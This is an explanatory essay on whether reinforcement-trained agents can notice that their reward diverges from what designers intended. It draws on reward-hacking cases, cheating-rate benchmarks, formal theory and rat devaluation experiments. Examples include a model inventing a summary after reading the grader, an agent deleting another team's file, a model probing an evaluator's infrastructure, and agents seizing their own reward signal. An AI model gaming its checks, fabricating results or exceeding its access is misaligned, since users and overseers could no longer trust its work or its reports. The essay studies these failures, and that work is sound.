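# Whether a reinforcement-trained agent can detect that its reward conflicts with intended values

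## Reward, intended values and three ways to detect a conflict

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation and takes an action; the situation changes, and the agent acts again. A separate piece of code turns what happened into a number, the reward, and the training process adjusts the agent so that it takes highly rewarded actions more often. Nobody shows the agent the right action, which is the main difference from training on labelled examples. Researchers first used the method for games and robots, and now also use it on language models.

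The intended values are what the designers actually want, and the reward is their attempt to express it as a number, which may be inaccurate. An agent might detect a difference between the two in three ways: its internal state might register the difference, its behavior might change because of it, or it might report it to someone. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others.

### How reward shapes an agent

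An agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In a modern agent, the policy is a neural network, and the network's weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Training changes these weights. In deployment, when people use the finished agent, the weights usually stay fixed and nobody computes a reward. The agent then has only what training left in its weights and what it can currently observe.

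Language models come to reinforcement learning with a policy already in place, because they have first learned to predict enormous amounts of human text. Developers then set them tasks that a grader can score, the grader being a test, a program or another model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, sets out one such procedure. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A program checks each one, comparing the solution of a maths problem with the known result or running the model's code against prepared test cases, and assigns a reward $r_i$ to answer $i$. The training process then compares each answer with the other fifteen by computing its "advantage":

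$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and four of the sixteen answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If one of the four "correct" programs passed its test cases only because the model wrote the expected outputs into the code, its advantage is also +1.73, because the formula doesn't account for how an answer got its reward.

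The everyday word "reward" is misleading here, because the number $r_i$ enters a calculation that happens after the answers are finished, and the model does not read it while writing. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer (2022) compares training to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. Eventually the dogs sit on command, although none of them has ever had a biscuit. Ringer offers this in place of the usual picture, in which a dog sits, gets a biscuit, likes it and so sits again. Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues from the same mechanics that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not include thoughts about reward. Turner restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from scored attempts. DeepSeek's procedure is one of these methods.

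Some agents do observe their reward. Designers can include it in the agent's observations, and some games show the score on the screen. For language models, indirect routes matter more. An agent with access to files may read the grader's code, or it may guess what is rewarded from what it has read about AI training. Even a complete record of past rewards would not be enough to detect a conflict, because reward data alone cannot reveal an error in the reward, as the next section explains. The agent also needs some information about what the designers wanted, from a source other than the reward.

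### Misspecified reward and reward hacking

The best-known example dates from December 2016, when OpenAI researchers were training agents on racing games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers wanted the boat to finish the course quickly and preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. The researchers used this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the boat raced.

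The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It circled there, timing its movement to knock the targets over just as they came back. Along the way it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

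A reward is misspecified when it ranks some behaviour differently from the intended values. For example, the CoastRunners score ranked circling in a lagoon above finishing the race. Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting such a difference. NIST, the US standards agency, applies the term to training, where a model converges on an unintended solution that earns high reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a slightly wider definition, which covers any action that scores highly on an evaluation function and that the model's developers or users did not intend. This definition is more useful for finished models, which no longer receive rewards but still face tests they can cheat on.

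Neural-network graders have gaps of their own. DeepSeek did not use them for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during long training runs. It did need a learned grader for general helpfulness, but it used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

Reward hacking does not imply that the agent detected a conflict between its reward and the intended values. The CoastRunners scoring code worked as written, and training found a policy that scored well. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the boat agent encoded "finish the race" as something anybody wanted, and it is hard to see where it could have learned this. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on a great deal of text about cheating on tests and usually has a description of the task. It has the information it would need to notice a conflict, so it is worth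 testing whether it does.

### Represent, act on, report

An agent represents a conflict between its reward and the intended values if its internal state encodes that the two diverge in a given case, so that a researcher could in principle detect this from the network's activity. The agent acts on the conflict if the conflict changes its behaviour, and reports the conflict if it truthfully states that the conflict exists.

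An agent can represent a conflict without reporting it or changing its behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes runs in which a model considers in its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces while working) whether a planned step would be cheating, and then takes the step anyway. If such a model also leaves this out when questioned, it has only represented the conflict. Similarly, a rat may keep pressing a lever out of habit for a food it has learned to avoid.

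A hypothetical coding agent illustrates action alone. Its trainers deducted points whenever it edited a file with "test" in the name, and in later tasks it leaves test files untouched, even where an edit would raise its score. By any behavioural measure it acts on the conflict, and does so in favour of the intended values. But it needs to encode only the file name, and it might well edit the tests if they were in a file called "checks".

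A report can also be true without showing that the model detected a conflict. A model might end every program it writes with a warning that the code may pass the tests without solving the task. The warning is true whenever the model has hacked the tests, but it would have appeared even if the model hadn't.

An agent can also act on a conflict by favouring the reward over the intended values. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model must complete several small tasks and save the answers, but the file for one task, an article to summarise, is empty. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw that the article was missing and opened the file containing the grading code, which checked only that an answer existed in the right format. The model then made up a summary. The gap between the check and the task clearly affected what it did. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count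 a run as gaming only if the saved answers don't mention the missing text, so the model also acted without reporting the conflict. It takes a different kind of experiment to establish whether models behave this way because of what they believe the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking.

When AISI questioned models about their cheating afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. These answers may not all have been dishonest. AISI allows that some models may have misunderstood what the rules permitted, and those models would have had no conflict to report because they had not represented one.

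### Conflicts with the designers and conflicts with the agent

A reward can conflict with what the designers want or, if training has given the agent anything worth calling preferences, with what the agent prefers. The boat's reward conflicted with what its designers wanted but not with its policy, which fitted the reward very well. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a language model has learned to flatter users, and its developers now train it with a reward for frankness that captures exactly what they want. That reward conflicts with the model's existing tendency but agrees with the intended values.

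Both clashes occur together in an example from Turner's essay. A person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and over time the robot comes to steer towards tidy rooms. It then realises it could press the button itself. Doing so would earn reward without any tidying, which is not what the designer wants. It would also strengthen the robot's tendency to press buttons, so it would tidy less in future, which gives the robot its own reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people mostly avoid chasing reward for its own sake for a similar reason, because given their current values they don't want to become the person it would make them. The essay argues for this without testing it experimentally, and Turner says that starting from a pretrained language model changes the situation in ways the essay does not analyse.

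The distinction affects how to interpret evidence. An agent may avoid a reward only because the reward conflicts with its own preferences, and this is evidence about the designers' values only if the agent's preferences match them. A language model may also know from its instructions what its designers wanted but have no inclination to do it.

### How common reward hacking is now

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, published new cheating rates on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It measures how often agents tamper with the scorer, reach a goal in a way that undermines it, or cross a boundary they should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a shared store of software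 builds. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
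| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is large for any one model. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of the leading models means little, but intervals of that size are too small to explain a gap between 4% and 60%. Gray Swan paid for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

AISI's figures, from July 2026, are closer together. In its tasks, a model must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system, within stated rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, across 475 runs per model, the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. One task was accidentally impossible, and a model working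 on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The two tests count different things, so the lower rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models in December do not by themselves show a decline.

The best evidence on whether reinforcement learning causes the behaviour comes from comparing models before and after it. In May 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first reinforcement training for reasoning. The second model gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was smallest in a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' reasoning. Averaged over tasks, the increase was 301% in coding and 43% elsewhere, which fits the heavy use of coding problems in training.

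*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger gap between two models that DeepSeek built on the same base: 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement alone. All of their training after the base model differed, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement alone caused the gap.

One explanation for part of the increase is that some of the earlier models in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' pairs could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The researchers also could not tell how much of the rise came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning. The rise is evidently not inevitable, since some current models score low. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and it attributes much of the variation to the details of how each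 developer trains its models. I think this also explains much of the December spread, where two Google models tested side by side can differ by more than 40 points.

These rates don't show whether a model detects the conflict. A model that hacks in 1% of runs may recognise the conflict and choose not to exploit it, or training may have removed the habit. Thaman found that 72% of hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale in the chain of thought, often one that presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. For instance, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented performance figures for a model it had never trained and described this as prioritising a valid submission under time pressure. The text shows that the model had worked out what the checker would accept, but not whether it also encoded that nobody wanted this.

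Behavioural tests can show that an agent acts on a conflict between its reward and intended values. Readings of its internal activity give evidence about whether it represents the conflict, but that representation may not affect what the agent does. A self-report is good evidence only where someone can check it against an independent record of what happened. Formal results show limits on what any agent could infer from its reward, and animal experiments offer a way to test whether a trained action still depends on the value of its outcome.

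## Formal results on inferring that a reward is wrong

An agent whose only evidence is its rewards cannot find out that they are wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a theorem to this effect in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* and worked out what further information would reveal the error. Other researchers have studied sources of such information, including the setting for which the designers wrote the reward and the designers' expectations and behaviour. Most of the agents in this work are idealised, in that they plan perfectly and hold explicit probabilities, but the main theorem covers every possible policy and so applies to more intelligent agents too.

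### True and observed reward

Everitt and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. They then split the reward in two. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ is what state $s$ is worth according to the designers' intentions, and the observed reward $\hat R(s)$ is the number the agent receives there. A corruption function $C_s$ connects them:

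$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In states where the reward is not corrupted, $C_s$ leaves the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so the robot receives the maximum reward of 1 whenever it stands there. In that state, $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1. The same notation covers an agent that hijacks its own reward channel and a badly chosen score like the one in CoastRunners, so a misspecified reward counts as corrupt even if every sensor works.

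The agent does not know which world it is in. It knows only a class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible worlds, each with its own true reward and corruption function. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy $\pi$ collects than the best policy for that world would:

$$\text{Reg}(\mu, \pi, s_0, t) = G^{*}_{\mu} - G^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the world, $s_0$ is the starting state, $G^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total true reward up to time $t$, and $G^{*}_{\mu}$ is the highest such total any policy can reach. The worst-case regret, $\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t)$, is the policy's largest regret in any world in the class.

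### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, and that the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then for any policy $\pi$, any starting state $s_0$ and any time $t$,

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{2} \max_{\check\pi} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi, s_0, t)$$

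In other words, the best policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. As a small example, suppose the household robot can choose between two rooms at every step.

| | Shower | Kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed reward in both worlds | 1 | 0 |
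| True reward in world A | 1 | 0 |
| True reward in world B | 0 | 1 |

In world A the sensor works and the designers want the robot in the shower, perhaps to clean it. In world B the sensor gives the reverse of the truth in both rooms. If the robot spends $k$ of its ten steps in the shower, it collects a true reward of $k$ in world A and $10 - k$ in world B. The best possible total in either world is 10, so the robot's regret is $10 - k$ in world A and $k$ in world B, and one of these is always at least 5. A robot that never leaves the shower has a regret of 10 in world B, the maximum. Splitting the time equally gives a regret of 5 in both worlds, which is half the maximum, as in the theorem.

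The robot sees the same states and rewards in both worlds, so nothing inside it can depend on which world it is in. If a part of its network were active whenever the robot "believed" its reward was wrong, that part would be as active in world A, where the reward is right, as in world B.

Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because if the reward could be corrupted in any way, the observed reward has no reliable connection to the true one. Designers usually get a good deal right, so the practical question is how much an agent must know about the possible errors to find them.

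### Letting states report on one another

Everitt and colleagues first limit the corruption by assuming that some states are safe, meaning that their observed rewards are certainly correct, and that at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least one half.

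Knowing that two rewards are wrong still isn't enough if the agent cannot tell which two. Suppose one agent maximises observed reward, and a second treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. Both can suffer an average regret per step of $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The second agent can do this badly because, after exploring, it settles on whichever state its beliefs favour. Another world in the class produces the same observations, but in that world the chosen state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while a state with a poor observed reward is the best.

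The agent learns the reward of the shower only by standing in the shower, where the sensor is faulty. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. Suppose that at most one of two states is corrupt, and that the agent is told in both that state 1 has reward 0 and state 2 has reward 1. This report could be false only if both states were corrupt, so the agent can be certain of the true rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner would see only the 0 while in state 1 and only the 1 while in state 2, so it could rule out only the possibility that the true rewards are reversed.

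An agent that can reach every state can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states, where $q$ is the maximum number of states that give wrong reports. With $q = 2$, observing a reward from five states is enough, because at most two of the reports are wrong and at least three agree on the true value.

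Comparing reports of the reward from different places works best for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is. It does not help if the designers wrote a bad scoring rule, because an agent that consults the rule from five places will get five reports with the same mistake. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors of human judgement probably need different assumptions, and that without any assumptions an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is consistently corrupt.

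An agent can also limit the damage from a wrong reward without detecting that it conflicts with the designers' wishes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* analyses quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among high-reward states instead of choosing the best one. Suppose one of 100 states is corrupt and the agent picks among those with an observed reward of at least 0.9. In the easy environment there are at least ten of these, so the agent has at least a 90% chance of picking a sound one, and its average true reward is at least 0.81.

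### The designed reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) have the agent treat the reward it receives as evidence about the reward its designer intended. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind and make sure it works in them, so the reward is good evidence of what they want only in those situations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation, where a listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

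The reward here is a weighted sum $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the path the robot takes, $\phi(\xi)$ counts features of the path, such as how many grass cells it crosses, and $w$ holds the weight of each feature. The designer's true weights are $w^*$, the weights they actually write down are $\tilde w$, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment they have in mind. The model assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

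A designer is more likely to write a given reward if an agent following it in the training environment would score well on the true reward. The number $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing such rewards, and at $\beta = 0$ the designer picks a reward at random. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written reward how probable each possible true reward is.

A simplified version of the paper's lava example shows what the agent gains. A robot loses 1 point for every step. On the training map, it can reach its target along a grass path of four steps or a dirt path of six. The designer writes a reward that subtracts another point for each grass cell, so the robot takes the dirt path. The designer has not thought about lava, so its weight in the reward is 0. Before seeing this reward, the robot assigns a 50% chance that the designer really wants it to avoid grass, and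 a 10% chance that the intended penalty for crossing a lava cell is 10 points.

If the designer minds about grass, the true value of the dirt path is −6 and that of the grass path is −8. With $\beta = 1$, a designer choosing between penalising grass and ignoring it would penalise it with probability $e^{-6}/(e^{-6} + e^{-8}) \approx 0.88$. If the designer doesn't mind, the values are −6 and −4 and the probability is about 0.12. Seeing a reward that penalises grass therefore raises the robot's probability that grass matters from 50% to 88%. Its probability that lava matters stays at 10%. The training map had no lava, so no reward could have sent the robot through any, and a designer who feared lava would have been just as likely to write this reward as one who didn't.

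The robot then starts work on a new map, where it can take a three-step shortcut across one lava cell or a five-step detour on dirt.

| How the robot plans | Shortcut | Detour | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the written reward literally | −3 | −5 | Shortcut |
| Averages over its uncertainty | −4 | −5 | Shortcut |
| Assumes the worst case | −13 | −5 | Detour |

After this reasoning, the robot still thinks it 90% likely that the written reward is right about lava, so it has not discovered an error. It has learned that the written reward gives it no reason to trust the lava weight. This uncertainty is justified, but the robot avoids the lava only if it also plans cautiously. If the training map had included the same shortcut, a designer who feared lava would almost never have left out a penalty for it, and the robot's probability that the reward is wrong about lava would fall from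 10% to below 0.01%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grid worlds. Their training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used the inference and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain during training, but one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The designed reward relied on one sensor, but a reward relying on the other would have worked equally well in training, so the robot went to a target that both sensors classified as a target. The method worked less well when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes classified it as the target.

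*Inverse Reward Design* notes that a robot this cautious would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one, and suggests that the robot ask the designer instead. A more basic limitation is that the model assumes the reward works in the environment the designer had in mind, whereas the CoastRunners reward failed in the game OpenAI chose it for. An agent that applied this reasoning there, with any confidence in its designers, would treat the boat's circling as evidence of what they wanted.

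### What the designer expected to happen

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, doubt that there is always a true reward to recover. They define misspecification in terms of what the designer expects the agent to do. Each expectation consists of a set of states, a comparison such as "=" or ">", and a number. The comparison is between the share of time the agent spends in those states, with later time counting for less, and the number. For instance, the expectation that the agent will never enter state $s$ is written $\langle \{s\}, =, 0 \rangle$.

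Designers also have beliefs about how the robot's world works, and these may be false. They choose a reward that would satisfy their expectations if their beliefs were true. The reward is misspecified if, in the actual world, at least one optimal policy for it violates at least one expectation. An agent that knew the expectations could therefore check its reward directly by comparing what the optimal policies would do with what the designers expected.

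Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor wants the robot to end up safe but has the switches confused. Rewards in this model belong to actions, and the robot cannot act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch, and rewards the wrong one. Rewarding the other switch would produce the outcome the supervisor wants, but they would reject that reward because they believe the switch leads to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that no single reward is both acceptable to this supervisor and correct in practice, so a search for the true reward, as in inverse reward design, cannot succeed here. The example depends on tying rewards to actions, since a reward for reaching the safe state would have given the right result whatever the supervisor believed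 about the switches.

Their algorithm handles the common case in which there are some states the robot must reach and others it must never enter. It assumes that the robot knows the designer's beliefs about the world, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Using the designer's beliefs, the robot finds every state that no optimal policy would visit. All the forbidden states must be among these, since the designer would otherwise have rejected the reward.
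2. It finds every state that all optimal policies would visit. All the goals must be among these.
3. Using its own knowledge of the world, it looks for a policy that reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If it finds one, it follows it without asking anything.
4. If not, it works out which states stand in the way and asks the designer whether it really has to avoid or visit them. It then removes the ones that don't matter and tries again.

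Mechergui and Sreedharan tested their algorithm on five kinds of grid world. The average number of questions it asked ranged from 1.4 in a small grid to about 14 in a grid of 121 states. A modified version of inverse reward design asked no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. I would give this comparison little weight, because the modified version left out the probabilistic inference at the core of the original method. The new algorithm guarantees no violations only if the answers it receives are correct and its model of the designer's beliefs is accurate, and the guarantee does not cover bugs in the reward code.

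The algorithm narrows down where a conflict could be, but only the designer's answer can establish whether there is one. An agent that starts with only a reward and some knowledge of its designer's beliefs probably can't do better.

### Why behaviour does not settle what people want

An agent could also watch what people do and infer a reward from it. Inverse reinforcement learning does this, usually by assuming that people act almost optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what an observer can infer without this assumption. They model a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$.

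For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that connects the two, because a planner can simply output that policy whatever the reward is. It follows that behaviour alone does not rule out any reward at all, even for an observer who can predict everything the person will ever do. Suppose someone eats cake every afternoon. Here are three explanations:

- They want cake and are good at getting what they want.
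- They want to avoid cake and always do the opposite of what would serve them.
- They want nothing in particular and follow a fixed rule that includes cake.

These explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation cannot separate them. Watching people in more environments can resolve some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one.

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little extra code, so "wants to avoid cake and plans backwards" is about as simple as "wants cake and plans well". The explanation with no wants needs little more code than the policy itself, which any explanation has to produce. A realistic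 account of a human is longer because it has to specify each bias and its strength, so preferring simpler explanations favours the wrong ones.

The argument about complexity is less certain than the basic theorem. How short a description is depends on the programming language, and the argument assumes a "reasonable" language, which nobody has fully defined. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the realistic account is more complex, and they support this with evidence about human biases.

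The best reply is in the paper itself. People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and an agent with suitable ones could make similar judgements. Inverse reward design already makes one such assumption, that the designer is fairly competent in the training environment. Asking people what they want helps only if we also assume that they mostly mean what they say. Even then, their answers can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

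### The task and the signal

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that the problem remains even when the reward is accurate. They find that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations can never distinguish a message from what the message is about. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them.

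Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. One hypothesis is that the agent should improve the world, and another is that it should make the camera see a high number. Both fit every reward the agent has received so far. If the agent held a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera, it would receive a reward of 1, as the camera hypothesis predicts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent has an incentive to take control of its own reward. Writing for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter add that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever.

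Decoupled feedback does not obviously solve this. A person's evaluation of the shower also reaches the robot as a message, so the robot could equally conclude that its goal is to receive favourable evaluations.

Cohen and Hutter say that their result needs a handful of assumptions, which they find plausible, and they limit it to agents that can interfere with their own feedback. The introduction to the interview raises the objection that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. Another objection is that a hypothesis can be irrefutable and still very unlikely. An agent that knew a lot about people would have reason to doubt that they built a device for measuring the state of the world because they enjoy pictures of the number 1. But the agent would need a source other than its rewards for this knowledge of people, so this objection gives up the idea that it can learn its goal from rewards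 alone.

The paper also raises concerns about five proposed remedies: short-sightedness, imitating people, quantilisation, risk aversion, and inverse reinforcement learning. Short-sightedness, quantilisation and risk aversion restrict how the agent acts on the ambiguity but leave the ambiguity in place. Inverse reinforcement learning gives the agent new evidence but faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

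### Evidence from outside the reward

To detect that its reward is wrong, an agent needs evidence from outside the reward and some reason to trust that evidence, though it may not need much evidence. *CoinRun* (2023) describes agents in a video game where the training reward fits both "get the coin" and "go right". One agent shows a person images of two possible reward functions and asks which is correct. After this single bit of feedback, it goes directly to the coin on new levels, while an ordinary agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The reward here was ambiguous rather than wrong, but the agent could not have determined from the reward which goal was intended.

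The main sources of outside evidence are these:

| Source | What an agent can learn from it | What it has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person's careful evaluation | How good a particular situation really is | The person judges well and the message arrives intact |
| Reports on a state from other states | Which observed rewards are faulty | Most of the reports are correct |
| The environment the reward was designed for | Where the reward is untested | The reward works in that environment |
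| The designer's expectations and answers | Whether an outcome is one the designer wanted | The answers are correct |
| People's behaviour | What people choose | How their choices relate to their wants |
| Text about human aims | What people generally want and object to | The text is mostly sincere and accurate |

Everitt and colleagues compare several of these sources. Watching a supervisor gives information only about situations within a few steps of the current one, so a faulty sensor can still mislead the agent. They rate stories and human evaluations more highly. An agent can hear a story almost anywhere, and a story can describe any situation, which makes it easier to meet the theorem's condition about multiple vantage points. They expect agents that combine sources to be safest, and note that people learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and what their parents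 tell them.

Language models learn from a great deal of text about human aims, including many explanations of other people's motives. A model that learns to predict these explanations can pick up the shared assumptions behind them without having to derive those assumptions from behaviour.

General knowledge of this kind does not determine what a particular designer wants. A model may learn from text that programmers usually object to code that returns fixed answers, but a user who needs a quick placeholder may want that. To tell the two cases apart, the model needs a description of the task or a chance to ask the user.

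## Animal experiments on rewards that lose their value

An agent may have everything it needs to work out that a reward is no longer worth pursuing and still behave as it was trained to. Psychologists have studied this in rats for more than forty years. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, give it a reason to dislike the food, and see whether it keeps pressing. The reward then conflicts with what the rat wants, not with values that someone intended it to have. But the experiments can separate knowing that a reward has lost its value from acting on that knowledge.

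An action is goal-directed if it changes at once when its outcome gains or loses value. A habit is an action triggered by a situation, regardless of its outcome's current value. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of a light switch. Someone who wants to read turns on the light for a purpose, but someone entering a dark room may reach for the switch automatically, even after it has broken. While the switch works, an observer can't tell whether the action is goal-directed or a habit.

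### The devaluation procedure

The standard test is outcome devaluation, which has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets or sugar solution.
2. The rat gets the same food without pressing. The experimenter then injects lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill, and the rat comes to dislike the food. Alternatively, the rat eats its fill of the food just before the test. Control rats fall ill at some other time, receive a harmless injection or fill up on a different food.
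3. The rat returns to the lever, but pressing now delivers nothing. The experimenter compares its pressing with that of the controls.

The test has to withhold food because a pellet the rat now finds disgusting would punish pressing, and the rat would soon press less even if it had never known what the lever produced. The rat learned in one stage that pressing brings pellets and in another that the pellets go with illness, but it has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. If it presses less than the controls when no food is delivered, it must have combined the two facts.

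Because the test withholds food, all rats gradually stop pressing the lever. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that the length of the test can therefore affect the conclusion. The gap between the groups is often widest early on, so a researcher who counts presses over a longer period is more likely to find no difference and infer a habit.

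### From 100 rewards to 500

Under the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1911 law of effect, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and the response the animal made in it, but the connection contains no record of what the reward was. Edward Tolman argued in 1932 that animals expect particular outcomes and act to obtain them. Both theories predict that a rat rewarded for pressing a lever will keep pressing it, so researchers could not tell from ordinary training which theory was right.

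Adams's first devaluation experiment, in 1980, supported Thorndike's view, because rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as controls. Adams and Dickinson (1981) then changed the training so that each rat earned 50 pellets at one press each and another 50 at an average of nine presses each. Rats that had fallen ill after eating the pellets now pressed less than rats that had experienced the pellets and the illness separately. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes this as the first report of the effect.

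Adams (1982) then varied the amount and kind of training. The table follows Nelson's account of three experiments. Every rat pressed once for each of its first 50 rewards. The numbers of presses are approximate.

| Training after the first 50 rewards | Rewards earned | Presses | Less pressing after devaluation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every press rewarded | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Every press rewarded | 500 | 500 | No |
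| One reward per nine presses, training over 2 days | 100 | 500 | Yes |
| One reward per nine presses, training over 10 days | 100 | 500 | No |
| One reward per ten presses, one session | 100 | 550 | Yes |
| One reward per ten presses, nine sessions | 500 | 4,550 | No |
| Nine sessions of free food without a lever, then one reward per ten presses | 100 | 550 | No |

Adams's results are less simple than the idea people often cite them for, that repetition turns actions into habits. Rats stayed goal-directed after pressing a lever about 500 times in two days, but not after the same number of presses over ten days. Free food had much the same effect as extra training.

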